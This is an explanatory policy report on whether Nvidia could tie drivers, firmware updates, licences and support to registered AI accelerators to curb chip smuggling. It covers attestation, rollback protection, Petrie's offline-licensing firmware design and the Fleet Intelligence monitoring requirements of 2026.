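# Tying drivers, firmware updates and support to registered AI accelerators

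## What does an AI accelerator need from its vendor after it is sold?

An AI accelerator is a processor that developers use to train and run AI models. Most are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. For years after a sale, the vendor continues to provide the buyer with software, software fixes, spare parts and engineers' advice. One idea in AI governance is for vendors or governments to record who owns these chips and where they are, chiefly because the United States restricts their export to China. A vendor could encourage owners to register their chips by providing continued support only for registered ones.

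Whether tying support to registration would persuade owners to register their chips depends on how much a chip still needs from its vendor after it is sold. Nvidia's chips need a full set of Nvidia's software before they can run anything, but they need much less from the company once that software is installed.

### From a PyTorch call to the silicon

A training job usually starts in PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the interplay between the "nvidia driver" and "cuda"?* describes what happens when a program creates a tensor (an array of numbers) in the GPU's memory. PyTorch opens its own library files, then the runtime of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and calls a runtime function that sets aside memory on the GPU. The runtime in turn opens libcuda, the user-space half of Nvidia's driver, which runs as an ordinary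 library beside the program. The other half, the kernel driver, runs inside the computer's operating system and controls the hardware. The chip also has its own firmware, low-level code that starts and manages it.

AI software also relies on other Nvidia libraries. cuDNN contains what Nvidia describes as highly tuned versions of the standard neural-network operations, and NCCL moves data between GPUs and between machines. Owners seldom download these from Nvidia themselves because PyTorch ships with its own copies, as a second forum thread, *Is NVIDIA driver already included CUDA and CUDA toolkit?*, explains. Without them, PyTorch would have no fast routines to call. Old versions still work on the chips Nvidia wrote them for, but may contain no code for newer ones. For example, CUDA 12.8 was the first version in which Nvidia supported Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, across all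 its developer tools.

Age matters because of how Nvidia packages compiled code. A program can carry machine code for particular chips, an intermediate form called PTX, or both. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* explains which chips can run each form. Each GPU has a "compute capability", a number such as 8.6, and machine code runs only on chips with the same first digit and an equal or higher second digit. Code for 8.6 therefore runs on an 8.9 chip but not on an 8.0 or 9.0 chip. When a program containing PTX runs, the driver can translate the PTX for any chip of equal or higher capability. An old program with PTX can therefore run on a chip that did not exist when the developer built the program, provided that the driver supports the chip.

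The driver is the only piece that does not come with PyTorch. Nvidia compares it to the "operating system of the GPU" and says every use of the chip requires it, including graphics. Frank had found this out by accident when he upgraded a laptop to a new version of Ubuntu Linux and PyTorch could no longer use the GPU until he reinstalled the driver.

An out-of-date driver does less damage. According to Nvidia's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, a new driver runs old software without conditions. An old driver also runs newer software within the same major version of CUDA, provided the program includes machine code already compiled for the chip and does not rely on PTX. Any driver from version 525.60.13 onwards will do for the whole 12.x series, according to the reply to Frank, whereas an 11.x driver will not ordinarily run a 12.x program. The owner can partly get round this by installing a package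 that puts a newer user-space driver on top of the old kernel driver, though Nvidia's *Forward Compatibility* warns of restrictions on features. Version trouble is common even among customers in good standing, and Nvidia calls mismatches with the user-space driver the most common source of failed installations.

Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver under the MIT and GPLv2 open-source licences, and according to its documentation, Blackwell and later chips work only with this open version. Owners still depend on Nvidia, because it warns that the kernel driver must match the release of everything it runs with, including the user-space half of the driver, which stayed closed. *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules*, a report on the first open release, described publication of the user-space source code as unlikely any time soon.

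Part of the firmware also comes in the driver package. Since the Turing generation, Nvidia's GPUs have included a small processor, the GSP, which takes over starting and managing the GPU. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* explains that the driver package includes the GSP's firmware files, though on some chips the driver can be set to run without them. Nouveau, a driver that volunteers wrote independently of Nvidia, could also run older gaming cards without the GSP firmware, but Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that it needs the firmware for the RTX 40 series and later cards.

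Nothing in this chain requires a connection to Nvidia while the job runs, and every file is on the owner's disk. If Nvidia cut off an owner, the owner could keep running existing programs on its current chips. The effects would be gradual, as new software required newer drivers and security holes went unpatched. The exception is a chip too new for any driver the owner has, which is unusable until someone supplies a copy of a driver that supports it.

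### What the vendor goes on supplying

Drivers and CUDA are the most important things Nvidia supplies after a sale, and the easiest to get. Its download page for data-centre drivers lists the H100 and H200 NVL, as well as the A800 and H800, versions made for China when export rules barred Nvidia from selling the originals there. On Linux, users usually get the driver with a one-line command that downloads it from a package repository. None of the commands in Nvidia's *Software Deployment Workflow* identifies the chip or its owner.

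Nvidia's CUDA toolkit is free of charge, but its use is subject to licence terms. ScanCode, a public database of software licences, lists the toolkit's licence under "Proprietary Free". Nvidia's (2020) licence for an earlier version grants a non-transferable right to use the toolkit, and only for purposes that the applicable law permits. Somebody with a smuggled chip may well be in breach of those terms, but can still download the toolkit.

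Security patches for the driver come in new releases, so anyone who can download those releases gets the patches. Under Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle*, an ordinary production branch (a numbered line of releases fit for data centres) gets quarterly bug and security fixes for one year, and a long-term branch gets three years of support. If an owner stays on a branch after its support ends, the driver still works but gets no more fixes.

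Firmware is harder to obtain than drivers, because the driver package leaves out some of a server's firmware, which is stored on the GPU boards and the circuitry around them. For the DGX, Nvidia's own brand of server, Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* directs owners to the company's Enterprise Support Portal for both the files and the program that installs them. The *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* describes a single archive there, with packages for the motherboard tray and the GPU tray. The GPU tray file is named after the type of machine, not a particular customer, so a copy would presumably work for another owner of the same model.

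Most other owners have to deal with whoever built their server. When tniro asked on Nvidia's forum how to update A100 chips in a Dell machine (*Looking for NVIDIA DGX A100 System Firmware Update utility*), the reply was that Dell would provide the firmware, tools and support. In its *PowerEdge* guidance, Dell tells H100 owners to search for the GPU model on its support site. H100 boards with very old firmware need an intermediate version before they can take the latest one, and Supermicro, another server maker, advises customers to ask its technical support for that intermediate version. On the newer GB200 systems, one of the update methods Nvidia documents requires a registered licence for Mission Control, its software for running large clusters.

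Nvidia already identifies customers through its enterprise licences. It includes five years of AI Enterprise, its main software subscription, with each H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL. To activate the subscription, the owner must first register the GPUs' serial numbers. Nvidia says a customer who has redeemed the certificate and opened an account can then enter the software catalogue, the support portal and the licensing portal. The customer now has what the industry calls an entitlement, a record that a particular customer or chip may receive a given service. Some of what the licence covers, including GPU drivers, is also available without it on Nvidia's public download page. Subscribers pay mainly for technical support and for tested combinations of software with known support periods.

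Engineers provide this help under contract. Nvidia includes support with every AI Enterprise licence, with agreed response times during local business hours. The contract may involve two companies. Cisco, for example, tells buyers of its servers with bundled H100 or H200 cards to activate the licence and to open software cases with Nvidia. Warranty replacement also depends on a contract, generally the one under which the server maker or reseller sold the machine. Unlike everything described above, a replacement board is a physical object, so it goes to one address and nobody can copy it.

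### Registration and attestation

A registered chip is one whose identity, owner and usually location the vendor or a government has on record. In the simplest form, the buyer reports a serial number and an address, and reports again when the chip moves or changes hands. The case for such a record is that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this point and cites a reported case involving 2,400 chips. A smuggler bought them from a reseller through a Malaysian shell company that he had created for the purpose. He kept them in a data centre there long enough to satisfy inspectors, then sent them on to China. A register based on buyers' reports would not have caught him at the start,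 because he could have registered all 2,400 chips at the Malaysian address.

Attestation checks the record against the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a message containing the number, its own identity and a fingerprint of its firmware, signed with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the random number prevents an owner from replaying an old answer. This establishes what the chip is and what it runs, but not where it is. To check location, CNAS describes timing the exchange from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and in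 practice closer, since networks are slower than light. A serious smuggler would have both resources and physical access to the chip, and CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not typically design commercial security features to withstand such an attacker.

### Why tie services to a register?

Registration has to offer owners some benefit, because by itself it gives them very little. It requires paperwork, discloses business information, and subjects the chip to any current or future rules for registered chips. If those rules bind only registered chips, some buyers will prefer unregistered ones, whether smuggled, resold, old or never enrolled. CNAS sees a similar effect in export controls as a whole, which give foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers.

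Most of the incentives proposed in the literature are for chip vendors rather than chip owners. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to exempt chips with suitable security features from new export restrictions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise suggest that vendors might adopt such features to sell to more countries, though they add that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls. These incentives give Nvidia a reason to build the features, but they give a company in Singapore that already has Nvidia's chips no particular reason to enrol them. The company does want drivers, firmware, patches and support, and Nvidia could make these conditional on enrolment.

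This tie is milder than what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, in which a chip will not work without a valid licence. Under the tie, an unregistered chip keeps running on whatever software its owner has.

Tying services to registration can serve two different purposes. The first is to reward an owner who is free to register. She registers if *V*, the value to her of the reserved services beyond that of the best substitute she could find, is greater than *C*, the burden of registering. Where *C* is small, a modest service may be enough.

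The second purpose of the tie is to penalise buyers of smuggled chips that cannot be registered because an honest entry would expose them. The cost of registering, *C*, is irrelevant here. The tie reduces the chip's value to the buyer by *V*, and he will still buy it if the remaining value exceeds the price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fully supported chip is worth 100 to both a lawful owner and a smuggler's customer, that the reserved services account for 10 of this, that registering costs the lawful owner 5, and that the smuggler charges 60. The lawful owner registers because the services are worth more than registering costs, but the smuggler's customer still buys because he gets a chip worth 90 for 60. The services would have to be worth more than 40 to deter him.

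Evidence that a tie works in one of these roles is therefore weak evidence that it works in the other. The penalty also affects people nobody meant to penalize, such as a second-hand buyer who cannot produce the original invoice.

Both calculations count only services that are excludable, which the vendor can in practice deny to one user while giving them to others. O'Gara and colleagues think hardware is promising to govern because it is physical and excludable, while data and algorithms are easy to duplicate and share. Drivers and firmware files are also easy to copy. If one registered customer passes on a copy that works in any chip of the same model, reserving the driver for registered customers has almost no use as a reward or a penalty, however badly the chip needs it. An engineer's time and a replacement board are much easier to withhold, but a chip can run for a long time without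 either.

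## How can a vendor give updates and support only to registered chips?

A vendor that wants to serve only registered chips has to check for registration at its support desk, on its download site, in the driver or in the chip itself. A check inside the chip is the hardest to bypass, but it also harms lawful owners the most when it malfunctions.

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a Blackwell chip, chip A, and registers it. A smuggler sells an identical chip, chip B, to a customer in Shenzhen, who cannot register it honestly without exposing the smuggling. Nvidia then releases a firmware update to fix a security hole, and both owners want the update.

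### Serial numbers and customer accounts

The simplest check is for the support desk to ask for a serial number and look it up. Nvidia already has records for some chips, because owners register serial numbers when they activate AI Enterprise. The check uses no cryptographic key, and nothing ties the number to the chip the caller has. The owner of an unregistered chip could give a registered chip's number, which a reseller or data-centre technician could have noted down. Nvidia might become suspicious if the same number turned up in Singapore and Shenzhen, but only if both owners called. The check works the same way whether or not the chip is online.

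A vendor can check that a chip is registered before providing engineers' time or a replacement board. The check is probably more reliable for boards, since the vendor can ask for the faulty one back and inspect it. It is nearly useless for firmware updates, because the owner of a registered chip can forward the file to anyone.

Nvidia can also require a customer account for the download. Its virtual GPU software requires an Enterprise Account, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Quick Start Guide*. The site checks the customer's identity and entitlements, but not which chip the file is for. Nvidia controls the entitlements and can close the account. The owner of an offline chip can download the file on another computer and transfer it with a USB stick.

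A chip owner with an account can log in and download the update, while an owner without one needs a friend who has an account or a shell company that can open one. A single download is enough for every chip of the same model, so Nvidia cannot tell from its logs how many chips received the update. Closing an account stops that customer from downloading the next update, but the customer keeps the files it already has.

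### Licence servers

A vendor can use a licence server to make customers keep renewing their permission to use software they already have. Nvidia already does this for virtual GPUs, which are shares of a physical GPU that a company can assign to virtual machines (computers simulated in software, usually several to a server). When a virtual machine starts, Nvidia's software inside it gets a licence from the licence server for a fixed period, and normally returns it at shutdown.

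The period is one day by default, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, though on Windows the customer can set it anywhere from 10 minutes to a week. A virtual machine that fails to get a licence works normally at first. After 20 minutes Nvidia's software slows down programs that use CUDA, and after 24 hours CUDA stops working.

That guide covers virtual desktops and graphics workstations. Nvidia's *Licensing* describes the version for AI, in which an unlicensed machine also runs at full capability for 20 minutes before its performance drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the server slows down similarly if it cannot get its licence back within a grace period. In both cases a valid licence restores full capability.

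Nvidia designed this system to collect payment for software, and it is poorly suited to tracking chips. By default, the server identifies a virtual machine by its MAC address, a number assigned to its network card. That card is simulated, and an administrator can usually choose its address. To use the system for registration, Nvidia would have to add a check on the physical GPU.

The vendor would also have to decide how to handle customers without an internet connection. Nvidia currently lets customers run a licence server on their own premises, with no connection to Nvidia, and load licences onto it by hand. A machine on an isolated network can instead use a licence file stored on its own disk. Since version 3.4 of the licence system, the file that sets up an on-premises server has been valid for three years from the day the customer downloads it.

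How quickly Nvidia could cut off a customer depends on who runs the licence server as well as on the length of the lease. A customer that uses Nvidia's cloud server and the default lease would lose access in about a day. If the customer runs its own server, its virtual machines could keep renewing their daily leases from that server for up to three years. Each machine also needs a token to reach the server. The token expires after 12 years by default, but it is no use without a licence to borrow.

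Suppose Nvidia put a similar check into the driver that comes with the firmware update, and the server lent licences only to registered customers. Both owners could install the new driver. Chip A would borrow a licence each day and run normally, while chip B would run very slowly after 20 minutes. The owner of chip B would then go back to the old driver, which doesn't have the check, and do without the update.

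For now, he could also avoid virtual GPUs. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clouds, explains that standard CUDA programs need no licence when they run directly on a server or in a virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself. Even if Nvidia extended the check to every driver, the check would run on a computer the owner controls. A skilled owner might remove it, as people have done with some of Nvidia's earlier software locks.

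### Attestation before an update

Attestation connects a request to a physical chip, which neither a password nor a MAC address can do. Nvidia built its attestation system for confidential computing, which protects data while the GPU processes it. Nvidia now also uses the system in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs.

In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user investigating the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gave a rough outline of the steps on the owner's machine. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the checks that follow.

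1. The software requesting the check generates a nonce, a random number for use only once, and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks the GSP, the GPU's management processor, for a signed report containing the nonce and a set of measurements, which are fingerprints of the firmware and driver in use.
3. The owner's machine sends the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, together with a certificate from the chip. The certificate contains the public key for checking the signature, and Nvidia vouches for it through a chain of further certificates.
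4. The service checks that the nonce is the right one, that the signature is valid, and that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and have neither expired nor been revoked.
5. The service compares the measurements with Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifests, which list the values that each version of the driver and firmware should produce. It returns a pass if they match and a fail if they do not.

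Fleet Intelligence repeats this every day, or whenever the owner asks. Nvidia issues the result as a signed token, so another program can check that it is authentic. A download site could therefore require a recent token before releasing an update.

The chip holds the signing key, but Nvidia controls the certificates needed to trust the chip's signature. Nvidia also signs the manifests and hosts them outside its customers' systems. The manifests are public, and a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, gives the command for listing them. The results include driver entries for Hopper.

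Fleet Intelligence currently offers attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. It can monitor Hopper chips but does not attest them. Hopper chips can produce the evidence for attestation, though, and the architecture check in *GPU Claims* lists both Hopper and the generation before it, Ampere. A register that relied on Fleet Intelligence as it is now would have to use something like serial numbers for H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips.

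Attestation by itself also doesn't show whether a chip is registered. According to Nvidia, it proves that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic firmware. Chip B is a genuine Nvidia chip, so it will pass every check in the list if nobody has tampered with its firmware. To tell the twins apart, Nvidia has to take the identity in the report and look it up in the register.

Nvidia has the information to do so, because it collects the GPU's unique identity and the IP address whenever somebody uses the attestation service. It could presumably also revoke chip B's certificate, which would make the chip fail attestation, but it would first have to learn that the chip had been smuggled. Chip B would also pass the lookup if it had a false entry like the one the Malaysian shell company could make. An IP address in Shenzhen might expose the smuggler, though he could send the request through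 a computer in Malaysia.

The owner of an offline chip can do part of the verification locally. Intel offers a verifier for Nvidia GPUs that checks the attestation evidence on the customer's own equipment. The verifier still needs Nvidia's manifests and up-to-date certificate status, so a machine with no outside contact cannot show that its certificate remains valid. The chip still works, however, and owners can ignore attestation if they do not use confidential computing, the mode that requires it.

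Investigators may still find it useful to know that a chip has gone offline. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that taking a chip offline is fairly easy but would arouse suspicion, because the chip would no longer be confirming that nobody had moved it. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, could then concentrate on the chips that had stopped reporting. This helps only with chips that were reporting in the first place, and some would have stopped for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown or a move to an isolated network.

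Suppose Nvidia releases an update only to chips that pass attestation and appear in the register. The owner of a chip that doesn't qualify can still get a copy from somebody with access to a registered chip, and the copy will work because the file is the same for both. When people can copy the file, attestation is therefore only modestly better than a password at restricting who can use it.

Attestation would be more useful for something the owner has to obtain repeatedly. Nvidia could, for instance, renew a daily licence only for a chip that had passed attestation that morning. Sharing a copy of yesterday's licence would achieve very little, provided that the driver or firmware enforced the expiry date and could tell which chip the licence was for.

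### Why a vendor cannot recall an update

The chip checks that an update came from the vendor, but not whether the chip's owner was supposed to have it. The vendor signs the firmware with a private key, and before starting, the hardware uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's description of this process on the H100 NVL, where a separate security device authenticates the firmware before the GPU can start.

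The same signature is valid on chip A and chip B. Checking it requires no connection to Nvidia, and this kind of signature doesn't need an expiry date. Nvidia can remove the file from its site and close the account that downloaded it, but every copy will still work on every chip that accepts that version.

A vendor could prevent updates from being reused on unregistered chips by making each file specific to one chip. The signed part of the file would include the chip's identity, and the chip would reject any file meant for another. This works only if the chip can already check that identity. If existing chips check only the signature and the version number, Nvidia would first have to get an update onto them that adds the identity check, and the owner of an unregistered chip would have no reason to install it.

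Rollback protection uses the version number to stop an owner from returning to old firmware. The chip stores a minimum version, *m*, in memory whose value can only increase. Firmware with version number *v* will start only if its signature is valid and *v* ≥ *m*. Vendors use this mainly to keep attackers from reinstalling firmware with known security holes, but it also determines whether a vendor can enforce a new condition on an old chip.

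Suppose both twins are running version 10 with *m* = 10, and Nvidia introduces a registration check in version 12. The owner of chip A installs version 12 and can later go back to version 11 to avoid the check, unless the installation raised *m* to 12. The owner of chip B stays on version 10 and can still install a leaked copy of version 11, which has no check. Nvidia cannot raise the minimum on a chip whose owner does not install the new version.

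Chips that have not yet shipped are easier to control. Nvidia can ship them with version 12 and *m* = 12, so a chip smuggled next year can't be rolled back to an unconditional version. Owners of chips already in use will come under pressure to update more slowly, as new drivers start to require newer firmware.

Mistakes are hard to undo for the same reason. If version 12 has a bug that lets owners skip the registration check, Nvidia can fix it in version 13 and raise the minimum version. But Petrie points out that anyone who hasn't installed the fix can keep exploiting the faulty release indefinitely.

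### Firmware that needs a fresh licence

The strongest design is offline licensing, in which the chip itself stops working when its license expires. Petrie describes a version that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update.

In Petrie's design, a government regulator issues licences. Each licence is a small signed file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

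When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence in local memory. It checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the identity in the licence matches the chip's own, and that the licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. If all three checks pass, the firmware records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and does no more computing unless it finds another licence.

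Petrie identifies three hardware features that the design requires:

- **Firmware verification**, so that an owner cannot load a version with the licence check removed.
- **Rollback protection**, so that an owner cannot return to a signed version from before the check existed.
- **Secure non-volatile memory**, which keeps its contents without power and is difficult for the owner to alter, so that the chip can remember which licences it has used.

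Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, though Petrie could not establish how much secure memory was free. The amount may matter a lot because one way to record used licences is to burn tiny fuses in the chip, which may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses can accept 100 licences in its lifetime. In the basic design, the chip also loses any unused allowance when it loses power, so it could start at most 100 times.

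Larger allowances would make the fuses last longer on a chip that rarely restarts, but the regulator would have to wait longer before it could stop the chip. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie's alternative is to have the chip generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign that request. The chip would then not need to keep a record of old licences, but its owner would need to contact the regulator at every start.

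Chips on isolated networks can use the basic design, which is why Petrie calls the licensing "offline". The owner collects the chips' identities, sends them to the regulator, by email if need be, and loads the licences that come back. An owner might stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent stockpiling, the regulator could ask for attestation that the chip had used its old licences before granting more.

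The regulator holds the private key that signs licences, and the vendor holds the one that signs firmware. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue one. The vendor's key is arguably more powerful, because whoever controls it can release firmware with no licence check. Petrie would rather not have vendors decide who gets a licence, since they might be reluctant to refuse a customer, but they could distribute licences on the regulator's behalf.

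If chips A and B both have this firmware and a raised minimum version, copying no longer helps. The owner of chip A can share the update and chip A's licences, but chip B will reject a licence issued for chip A. To keep chip B running, its owner has to apply to the regulator under false pretences and risks being caught if an inspector asks to see the chip.

The other way to defeat a lock is to attack the hardware, for instance by interfering with the circuits that count clock cycles. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only design is open to physical attacks, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Burga wants the cost of defeating a lock to rise with the number of chips. This may be enough against a smuggler with a few thousand chips, but it is much less reassuring against a government. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against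 well-resourced physical attackers among the problems that still need research, and Burga would not rely on such features to make exports to China or Russia safe.

Petrie roughly estimated in 2024 that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, although he did not have access to the chips' internal designs. Installing it on chips that customers already own could be harder, because somebody has to persuade the owners to accept firmware that can switch their chips off. Petrie suggests that governments compel them where possible. Failing that, BIS could make the update a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, or the vendor could make it a condition of the warranty. Those incentives might well work on the owner of chip A, but the owner of chip B probably has no valid warranty and buys his chips without BIS's approval.

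## Which services are tied to registration or monitoring today?

Nvidia's support contracts allow it to refuse support to customers who have not registered their chips, but anyone can still download its drivers and CUDA. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators, would have to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia gave no start date and named no penalty for refusing.

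### Support contracts

Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) require a customer to register its products before Nvidia owes it any support. The registration includes the address where the customer has installed them, "as applicable". Nvidia can close the customer's account if the details given for it are false. This is close to the simplest kind of register, because the terms require no proof from the chip itself and don't explicitly require the customer to report again if it moves the chip to another of its buildings.

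In return, the customer can call on Nvidia's engineers at any hour for serious faults. Nvidia aims to respond within an hour if a fault has halted the customer's business, and within two hours if important functions have failed. The contract also covers security patches, fixes and new versions of the software.

According to Nvidia's support documentation, each support entitlement identifies the customer's account, the product and, where applicable, the serial number. Nvidia uses this record to check whether the customer qualifies for help or a replacement part, and to track updates and patches. A vendor that wanted to tie support to a register of chips would therefore have little to build, at least for customers with contracts.

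The existing system works badly as a register when chips are resold. Under the 2025 terms, support ends when the chip passes to another party, and the first owner cannot transfer the contract. (The support documentation is slightly less strict, stating that Nvidia "may" end the entitlement.) If the company in Singapore sells chip A to a university, the chip loses its support, even if the sale is lawful and the university is happy to give its address. The university could ask Nvidia for a new contract, but the terms do not promise it one. Even a customer that only let its support lapse has to pay for the gap as well as the new period, plus any reinstatement fee.

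This is ordinary commercial practice, but it doesn't help a register, because the record goes out of date when a chip is resold and the new owner has no assurance that registering it will bring any support. If Nvidia wanted support to reward registration, it could start by transferring the support entitlement to second-hand buyers who register their chips.

Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) requires customers to count their equipment every year with an Nvidia account manager and lets Nvidia visit the site to check the count. A customer that has underpaid by more than 5% also pays for the audit.

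These audits are meant to collect support fees, so they penalize customers who have more chips than they have paid to support. A smuggler instead has fewer chips on site than he bought. An accurate count might expose him too, but he has every reason to avoid a contract that includes one.

Customers mostly get replacement hardware through companies other than Nvidia. Under both contracts, if Nvidia's engineers trace a fault to the GPU, the customer has to return it through the server maker. Nvidia's *Product Warranties* also directs most customers to their distributor or reseller first. It lists gaming cards, workstation cards and the small DGX Spark computer, among other products, but no data-centre GPU such as the H100, and it sets no general rule on resale. Whether the second owner of an H100 server can claim on the warranty therefore depends largely on Dell, Supermicro or whichever company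 built the machine. Nvidia would need these companies' cooperation to reserve replacement boards for registered chips.

### "No service, support, or updates"

In July 2026, Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying business documents, in an investigation into the smuggling of Supermicro servers to China. They did not accuse Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* quotes a company spokesperson as responding that "any diverted products would have no service, support, or updates".

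This is Nvidia's plainest public statement of the tie. It is more believable for support than for updates, because anyone can still download CUDA and Nvidia's ordinary drivers, including their security patches. The customer in Shenzhen can therefore install most of what Nvidia publishes for chip B without dealing with anyone who could refuse him.

The spokesperson may have meant the updates that Nvidia supplies under contract, such as the firmware archives for its DGX servers. If so, the statement is roughly right, although a customer with a contract could still pass the files on. If the spokesperson also meant ordinary drivers, Nvidia's download system has no way to enforce that policy. The spokesperson did not explain how Nvidia would keep an update from a particular chip, and gave no example of a chip it had cut off.

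Nvidia would also have to know that somebody had diverted the chip. An address in China would not prove diversion, because the US government now licenses some sales of older chips there, reportedly 75,000 units for ten Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The 2025 support contract's list of restricted places includes Russia, Iran and North Korea but not China. Nvidia notes that the list may be incomplete, and it separately forbids exports that lack a legally required licence.

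Nvidia would have to trace the serial number through a long chain of sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who add other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. He said the chips went astray at "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

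Server makers may be able to trace a machine when Nvidia cannot. Three days before the hearing, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte announced that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Nvidia and Gigabyte could refuse to repair such machines if they had the serial numbers.

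### How Fleet Intelligence became a condition

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. Nvidia had spent much of 2025 resisting proposals in Washington for controls built into its chips. In August, it argued that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

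Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate which country a chip was in, based on how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. CNAS had described this timing method a year earlier.

Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes Nvidia's monitoring service as it worked at launch. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its own servers, and the agent sends data about the GPUs to a dashboard on NGC, Nvidia's cloud platform. There the customer can view its whole fleet, a single site or a single machine. The agent cannot switch a GPU off or change how it behaves. Jacobs thought the service was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

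Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free, for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* lists what the service's agent collects: how busy each GPU is, its memory traffic, power use, temperature and memory errors, and the state of the links between GPUs. Operators can use this data to find machines that are idle or about to fail. Nvidia also published the agent's code so customers could see what it sends. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried the service early and gave Nvidia feedback.

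The monitoring is itself an excludable service, because only owners who enrol their chips can get it. By the end of November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's count. By comparison, Nvidia's own DGX Cloud, whose operation informed the design, used hundreds of thousands. The tool is free and fairly useful, but it probably covered only a small minority of Nvidia's customers' chips. The count does not show how many of the enrolled chips were outside the United States, or in the countries through which smugglers work.

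The first condition applied to Southeast Asia. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Bloomberg report of 6 November 2026 that computing providers there would have to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The service otherwise remained voluntary, and it was unclear whether existing partners would have to join, according to Exame's account of the Bloomberg report, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

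Nvidia gives partner status to companies that rent out computing on its technology, such as Lambda and Nebius, and presents them as a network of providers that AI developers can use instead of building a data centre. The status is of some use to a company that needs to attract customers, but much less to someone who wants chips for their own use, and none to a buyer in Shenzhen who wants to avoid Nvidia's notice. The condition therefore rewards legitimate cloud companies but hardly penalises smugglers' customers.

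*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia extended the idea on 30 November to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. Nvidia did not publish a list of the companies affected, but *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) suggests that they could include Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius. IREN was already using the service.

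Even if every neocloud complies, the requirement as Nvidia announced it applies only to companies that rent out accelerators, so it doesn't cover a manufacturer or bank that buys servers for itself. The smuggler's shell company in Malaysia could have claimed to be buying servers for its own use.

AMD and Intel are also developing tools for monitoring large clusters, according to ServerNews. Such a tool creates a tie only if the vendor makes something else, such as driver updates or support, depend on using it.

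### Who sees where the chips are?

Nvidia's announcement left the checking to its customers. Fleet Intelligence lets them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS would ask a neocloud where its chips were, and the neocloud would use the tool to answer. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia does the verifying, but the press release is better evidence of what the company promised.

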